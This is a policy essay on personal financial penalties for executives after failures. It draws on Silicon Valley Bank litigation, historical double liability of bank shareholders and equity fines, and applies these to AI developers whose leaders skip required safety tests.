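Legge's *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit* reports findings that Silicon Valley Bank's officers kept buying long-term bonds after the bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk, causing at least $4.52 billion of losses. They also ended contracts that protected the bank against rising rates, and in December 2022 they approved a $294 million dividend to the parent while the bank was in dire financial condition. The chief financial officer received his highest cash bonus in 2021, about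 $1.4 million, which is about 0.03 percent of the $4.52 billion.

Freeman ruled in February that California law holds officers to an ordinary negligence standard, while the business judgment rule gives directors more protection (Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026)). In August, she found that the directors had not been grossly negligent in approving the dividend. Her reasoning should help the FDIC more against the six executives than against the 11 directors. It does not settle the FDIC's suit, because a different judge is hearing it and the 17 defendants were not parties to the trust's case.

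Law360's *SVB's CEO Was Paid Millions As Risk Rating Slid, Judge Told* reported that Gregory Becker, Silicon Valley Bank's former chief executive, acknowledged selling nearly $30 million of stock and receiving multimillion-dollar payouts while regulators were downgrading the bank's risk management. If the government had put the bank's parent company into a Title II receivership, the FDIC could have tried to reclaim any of that money he received in the two years before the receivership. In an ordinary bank failure, the FDIC has to win a damages suit before it can recover such money.

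### Five years' pay for negligence

Logue and colleagues want Congress to create a civil penalty for bank executives whose negligence substantially increased the risk of failure. The FDIC would not have to prove that the bank would have survived without the negligence. A case could start after either a receivership or emergency government aid given because of the bank's own problems. Ordinary central bank loans and rescue programmes open to all banks would not count.

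The normal penalty would be five years' total pay, including shares, housing and private flights. It would triple for gross negligence, intentional misconduct or crime. An executive paid $10 million a year would owe $50 million, or $150 million if the penalty tripled. Insurance could not cover the penalty. Five years, roughly the length of a business cycle, is meant as a starting point rather than a calculated optimum.

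They prefer a negligence standard to a penalty for every failure because no executive could pay for the full damage of a bank collapse. For example, over five years, a careful strategy would cost the same executive $3 million in lost bonuses and reduce the chance of failure from 10 to 8 percent.

| Rule | Expected penalty if careless | Expected penalty if careful | Saved by being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
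| Five years' pay after any failure | $5 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| Two years' pay for negligence | $2 million | 0 | $2 million |
| Five years' pay for negligence | $5 million | 0 | $5 million |
| Five years' pay for negligence, imposed in half of cases | $2.5 million | 0 | $2.5 million |

Care saves the executive more than the $3 million it costs only under the third rule. A negligence rule rewards care more strongly because a careful executive owes nothing even if the bank fails. But the advantage disappears if the authorities act only half the time, or if an insurer pays. The authors would therefore limit regulators' discretion and suggest letting private citizens bring cases for a share of the penalty.

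They consider criminal law a poor substitute. Senior executives delegate most of their work, so prosecutors can seldom show that one person both committed the act and had the necessary intent. A bank can also fail because of bad decisions that were not crimes.

### Would able managers stay away?

A large personal penalty could discourage good candidates from running banks. Logue and colleagues reply that a careful executive would pay nothing. They reject penalising executives for every failure, partly because few qualified people would accept that risk.

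But courts make mistakes, and a careful decision can look careless just because it turned out badly. If a court wrongly blamed the careful executive in a quarter of failures, the expected cost would be 8 percent of a quarter of $50 million, or $1 million over five years. That is 2 percent of the executive's pay, which a bank could add. A cautious person would want more, but probably not so much that large banks couldn't find candidates.

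The objection is stronger for small banks, which the proposal also covers. A manager who earns $200,000 a year would owe $1 million. Since the penalty is based on pay before tax and living costs, it could exceed everything the manager has saved. A lower multiple for modest salaries would reduce that problem.

There is some historical evidence that personal liability makes bankers more careful. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marriage laws protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose, and their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The paper found no sign that the lower liability increased investment in the surrounding counties. It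 doesn't measure how many people a modern penalty would drive away.

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen would focus on holding directors liable, require bad faith, and give them a duty to look for signs of misconduct. She worries that a negligence rule would make managers too cautious. Logue and colleagues reply that courts could compare a banker with thousands of others and look for basic failures, such as ignoring repeated warnings from the bank's own risk staff.

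Courts could not make that comparison for AI, because only a few companies build the most powerful models and their methods change every few months. The safety conditions of public reinsurance could provide a clearer standard. A leader who knowingly released a model that had failed a required test would have broken a written rule, so a court would not have to decide what a reasonable AI executive would do. The penalty could apply once the reinsurer had to pay victims or an authority took control of the developer, even if it was solvent.

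Pay would be a poor basis for setting the penalty. OpenAI's tax filing lists Sam Altman's 2023 pay as about $76,000, so five years' pay would be about $380,000 and the triple penalty about $1.1 million. Other founders take modest salaries but own shares worth billions. An AI law could set the penalty at five years' pay or a fixed share of the leader's holding in the developer, whichever is greater.

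Existing clawback rules would seldom penalise managers for AI harm. Companies listed on US exchanges must recover up to three years of excess bonuses if they have to correct their accounts. A skipped safety test would not trigger this rule unless the company also had to correct its accounts.

### When bank shareholders owed a second payment

From the 1860s until the 1930s, shareholders of national banks in the United States had double liability. If a bank failed, they lost their shares and could also owe up to the shares' par value, or face value, which for a bank was often close to what the first investors had paid. Many states had the same rule for the banks they chartered.

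A person with ten shares of $100 par value could therefore owe another $1,000. If the receiver needed only 60 percent of the maximum to pay creditors, that person owed $600. Shareholders did not have to cover what others could not pay. From 1913, people who had sold national bank shares in the 60 days before the failure could still be liable.

Macey and Miller (1992), in *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders*, found that receivers of national banks collected about half of what they demanded from shareholders under double liability to repay creditors.

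Studies disagree about whether extra shareholder liability also made banks safer. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had only limited liability got into trouble 29 percent more often than banks whose shareholders had extra liability. The gap remained when the researchers used national banks, which followed the same rules in every state, to account for local economic conditions.

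*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018), however, found no evidence that double liability had reduced risk before the Depression, though depositors at banks with double liability were less likely to withdraw their money during it. The paper compared New York, where state banks had double liability, with New Jersey, where they did not, and also used national banks as a check.

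Both results could be right. Extra liability may have prevented some failures by calming depositors, without making bankers more careful. Depositors who felt safe also had less reason to watch their bank, which may have offset some of the extra care shareholders took. An AI law could not count on preventing failures by calming depositors, because people injured by a model cannot start a run on the developer.

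Double liability lost support when thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s. Receivers were billing people who had already lost their savings, and the rule had not stopped the failures. Critics also said the rule discouraged investors from buying bank shares when banks badly needed capital. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933 and exempted new national bank shares from double liability. In 1935, Congress allowed national banks to end the liability on older shares from mid-1937, and most states dropped their own rules.

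An AI law would need a measure other than par value, which technology companies usually set at a fraction of a cent. A billion shares with a par value of $0.0001 would add only $100,000 of liability. Congress could instead set the extra liability for the developer in the worked example at, say, $10 billion, divided among its shareholders. If a receiver collected half, the public bill for the $50 billion disaster would fall from $20 billion to $15 billion. The owners' possible loss would also double from $10 billion to $20 billion, so they would have more reason to care how large a disaster became.

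Collecting the extra liability from an AI developer's shareholders would be harder than collecting it from those of a small-town bank. A listed developer may have millions of shareholders, many of them abroad or invested through pension funds. Limiting the liability to founders, directors and anyone with more than 1 percent of the shares would make it cheaper to collect and spare people with little influence, but large investors might respond by staying just below the limit. Requiring the developer to sell loss-absorbing debt and keep the proceeds in reserve would avoid the need to collect from shareholders, though it would cost more before any disaster.

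### When the developer can pay every claim

In the worked example, shareholders keep $5 billion if the harm is only $5 billion. Congress would have to authorise a separate penalty to take any of that money.

The penalty could depend on what the developer gained from the breach. If skipping a test brought in an extra $500 million and the authorities caught one breach in four, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Victims' claims would add to the cost of cheating, but a breach that hurt nobody would produce no claims and would still need a penalty.

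A fine is the simplest method. The developer would pay $2 billion in cash, and the value of its shares would fall from $5 billion to $3 billion. But it would have less money for safety staff and for compensating people whose injuries came to light later. US bankruptcy law places most fines behind other unsecured claims in a liquidation, and an AI law should similarly hold the fine in reserve for injury claims until the deadline for filing them has passed.

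If the company paid the fine in new shares, it would keep its cash. John Coffee proposed this "equity fine" in 1981 in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"*, with the shares going to a fund for crime victims. If the developer has 100 million shares worth $50 each, it could issue about 67 million more to a compensation fund. The fund would own 40 percent of the company, worth $2 billion, and each existing share would fall to $30. The Johns-Manville trust similarly held shares for asbestos victims, but as compensation rather than as a penalty.

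The fund would profit if the developer grew, so it might put the developer's sales ahead of safety. Giving the fund non-voting shares and a deadline for selling them would limit this conflict. The proceeds from the sale could pay later victims or reduce the levy on other developers.

Forfeiture can target particular owners. If the founders held 20 percent of the shares, forfeiting them would cost the founders $1 billion without reducing other investors' holdings. The forfeited shares would have to go to the compensation fund, because cancelling them would make everyone else's shares more valuable, including those of any investors who had pressed for an early release.

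| Penalty | Effect on the company's cash | Who loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $2 billion | Falls by $2 billion | All shareholders | Less money for safety and later claims |
| New shares worth $2 billion | Unchanged | All existing shareholders | The fund profits from the developer's growth |
| Founders forfeit their shares | Unchanged | Founders | Raises at most $1 billion here |

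The Constitution limits all of these penalties. The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines, and the Supreme Court struck down a forfeiture in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) because it was grossly disproportionate to the offence. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court ruled that the securities regulator could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because the defendant had a right to a jury. An AI authority would be safer asking a court to impose the penalty.

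The developer could also agree to the penalty in its reinsurance contract. This would give it fair warning, but courts usually refuse to enforce a contractual payment far larger than any reasonable estimate of the loss. So Congress would still need to put the penalty in a law.

Restrictions on growth could hurt owners without taking anything from them. After the Wells Fargo scandal, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing its assets beyond their end-of-2017 level, and did not lift the limit until June 2025. An authority could similarly forbid an AI developer to train a larger model until it had fixed its safety procedures. Much of a developer's value depends on future products, so even a short ban might cost shareholders more than a fine, and it would also address the danger directly.

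### Founders, staff, cloud partners and foundations

A penalty on all shareholders would fall on very different kinds of owner. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its charitable foundation held about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Later fundraising will have changed these figures. A $10 billion penalty divided in proportion to those holdings would have cost the foundation about $2.6 billion, Microsoft $2.7 billion and everyone else $4.7 billion.

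OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's board, so it can do more than an ordinary investor to prevent a breach. Exempting foundations because taking money from a charity looks unfair would also encourage founders to hold their shares through one. If the public wanted to protect a foundation's charitable work, the law could let the foundation pay its part over several years.

A cloud company can be both a shareholder in an AI developer and its supplier. If it loses money on its shares, it may still collect everything the developer owes it for computing. It also has unusual influence over the developer's safety because it can withhold computing, so a penalty on its shares might do more good than the same penalty on a pension fund.

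Whether staff should also lose their shares is a harder choice. Engineers often hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, and many will have had nothing to do with the breach. If they lose those shares, they may leave just when the company needs them to repair the model. The prospect of losing them would also give staff a reason to hide a breach. The law could exempt staff below senior rank and let any employee who reported the breach early keep their shares.

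Founders with special voting shares have the most control over a developer, so they have the weakest excuse for its failures. They may also have sold many of their shares before the accident. The old 60-day rule for bank shareholders would be too short, because a developer's leaders could know about a skipped test for a year or more. Dodd-Frank's two-year period for recovering profits on share sales would be a better model.

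### Starting again elsewhere

A leader who has lost a company may still have a reputation, a team and willing investors. John Meriwether ran Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly collapsed in 1998, and he opened another hedge fund in 1999. That fund closed in 2009 after heavy losses. A ban from banking would not have stopped him, because hedge funds do not need a bank charter.

AI leaders could return even faster. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion by September. Nobody had accused him of breaking safety rules, and investors might hesitate to back someone who had broken them. But a founder with rare technical knowledge would probably still find some backers.

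Banning someone from banking works because every insured bank is supervised and must obey the ban. The United States has no general licence for AI developers, but Congress could refuse public reinsurance to any developer that gave a banned person a senior job, a board seat or a controlling stake. That would matter only if developers needed the reinsurance to get customers, loans or computing power. Congress could strengthen the ban by also forbidding cloud companies to supply large amounts of computing power to a business that a banned person controlled.

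Leaders can also leave for another company before a case begins. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of the start-up Inflection AI and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection continued as a smaller business. The deal had nothing to do with a safety breach, but a developer under investigation could use the same kind of deal to move its people and technology to a rival and leave its debts behind. A receiver would need the power to reverse such a deal if the rival had paid too little, and a ban would have to cover former leaders as well as current ones.

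The authority might still need a banned leader's help for a few weeks, since nobody else may know how a dangerous model works or where its copies are. It could keep that person as a paid adviser with no power to make decisions, and start the full ban once other engineers had taken over. Enforcing the ban abroad would depend on other governments, and a country that wanted its own AI industry might welcome someone the United States had banned.
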